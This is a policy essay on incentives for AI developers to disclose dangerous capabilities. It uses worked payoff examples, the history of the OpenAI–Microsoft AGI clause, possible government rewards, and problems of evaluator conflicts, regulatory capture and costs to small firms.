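Competition to report first could also motivate disclosure. Suppose the narrow-lead developer sees a 30% chance that an outside researcher will report its model's dangerous capability first, and that it would then lose 20 through reduced trust and a tougher investigation. Staying silent adds an average loss of 6, which is more than the 4 needed to persuade this developer to disclose but wouldn't be enough to persuade the leader.

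This pressure is strongest after a model's release, because outside researchers can't test a model they can't use. A clearing house would probably learn about the capabilities of released models sooner than about secret training methods.

### When Microsoft's rights depended on AGI

The closest that a major AI developer has come to tying commercial rights to a breakthrough was in a private contract. For years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were due to end once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the changes:

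- **2019:** OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.
- **2023:** An undisclosed agreement set a financial test. As The Information reported in December 2024, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.
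- **October 2025:** An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Until then, Microsoft kept its exclusive rights. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.
- **April 2026:** Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive and now lasts through 2032. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the clause is dead.

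The clause was almost the reverse of a rights-for-disclosure bargain. A declaration would have taken rights away from OpenAI's partner, and OpenAI would have benefited by regaining control of those rights rather than by receiving new ones. The clause also did not depend on whether the technology was dangerous.

It is still a useful example because the party that declared the breakthrough had a large financial interest in whether the declaration was accepted. Suppose ending Microsoft's rights a year early was worth $10 billion to OpenAI, and a rejected declaration would cost it $1 billion in legal fees and embarrassment. OpenAI would gain on average by declaring AGI as soon as it saw more than a 9% chance that the panel would agree. If the rights had five years left and were worth $10 billion a year, a 2% chance would be enough. Microsoft would have reason to dispute even a sound declaration.

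Developers have less reason to disclose a capability if disclosure would lose them money. If declaring a dangerous capability would cost a developer $10 billion in delayed sales, and the chance of detection is 20%, the developer gains on average by staying silent unless the penalty is more than $50 billion.

The October 2025 panel could reject a false declaration by OpenAI, but it had no role if OpenAI declared nothing. Profit is harder to exaggerate than intelligence, but it is a poor measure of danger. OpenAI and Microsoft could also have argued about the profit test, because it reportedly depended on what OpenAI's systems were able to earn.

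An oversight team can avoid much of this distortion by paying for an accurate and timely report instead of a particular conclusion. The payment would be the same whatever the tests found, as with the US reward for testing medicines in children.

### What could a government offer a leader?

A leading US laboratory already has much of what a government might promise it:

| Possible reward | What the laboratory has already | Main drawback |
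|---|---|---|
| Permission to deploy | Freedom to release models without a federal licence | Congress would have to require a licence first |
| Exclusivity | A lead over its rivals, and secrecy | It is hard to enforce for a training method |
| Protection from spies | Its own security staff | Officials learn more about its systems |
| Electricity | Whatever it can buy or build | It speeds up the laboratory's next advance |
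| Protection from lawsuits | Ordinary legal defences | It weakens the reason to be careful |
| Permission to cooperate with rivals | Freedom to share most safety research | Companies could use it to limit competition |

Protection from lawsuits has become more attractive since California sued OpenAI. Early drafts of another California bill, SB 813, offered some protection to developers who had their AI models certified by private bodies approved by the state. Certification would have helped a developer defend itself if someone sued over an injury or property damage. But it required the developer to meet a standard, not to report how it trained the model.

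A government could protect the report and leave the developer liable for any harm. Prosecutors and victims could not use the report as evidence, but they could still bring a case over an accident and prove it in other ways. This would remove a reason to stay silent without reducing what the developer owes for an accident. The protection is probably worth less to the developer than full immunity, and a court might still have to decide whether a piece of evidence came from the report.

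Permission to cooperate may appeal most to developers that want to slow down but fear that others won't. Rival companies that agree to delay their products risk breaking antitrust law. The government could review a narrow agreement in advance and approve it for companies that report their advances. The reports would also show whether anyone was breaking the agreement.

A licence to deploy is still, in theory, the strongest offer for a developer with a wide lead, but it requires a law that many developers might oppose. New York Assemblymember Alex Bores has accused technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, according to Axios.

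### Competition, capture and smaller companies

Any of these rewards could strengthen companies that are already powerful. Exclusivity is the clearest case, because the laboratory with the widest lead might also receive a legal monopoly. This is another reason to prefer cash or a licence to deploy, or at least to require the holder of exclusive rights to license the method to rivals.

A second antitrust problem is that evaluators who check several laboratories could carry information between them. METR, for example, works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator who hinted that one company was about to pause could help the other set its own pace, even without revealing any method. OpenAI's protocols for assessors include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods".

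Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it is meant to regulate, is harder to prevent. The companies now choose their own evaluators and set many of the terms. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group, for its work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

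If an evaluator earns $2 million a year from a laboratory and hopes to keep the contract for five years, a harsh report could cost it up to $10 million. Transluce avoids this risk by refusing payment for its pilot, but it still needs money to pay its staff. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem is partly money, because evaluators need a viable way to support themselves.

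A levy on all large developers could pay for evaluations, and an independent body could assign the evaluators. Evaluators would then have less to fear from upsetting a particular developer, although the industry might still lobby to cut the levy.

Commercial rewards make capture more tempting, because there is more to gain from influencing an official who can grant something worth $20 million than one who can only write a report. Fixing the rewards in statute would give officials less discretion over them. The team could also publish how much it has granted in total and how often it has refused, without revealing any breakthrough.

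Smaller companies have a different complaint, which is that reporting costs take a larger share of what their advances are worth. If a report costs $2 million in tests and legal advice, that is 2% of the value of a $100 million advance but 40% of a $5 million one. A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would exempt most small developers, and the team could pay the reporting costs of the rest. Companies shouldn't be exempt just because they are small, since a small company can also make a dangerous advance.

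Smaller rivals could also object that the largest rewards go to leaders. If a reward only makes up for what a leader loses by reporting, the leader is no better off than if it had kept the breakthrough secret, and its rivals are no further behind. But the team will sometimes give too much, and electricity or computing power can help a leader in ways that are hard to value. Smaller rivals therefore have a stronger case against rewards of electricity or computing power than against a modest cash payment.
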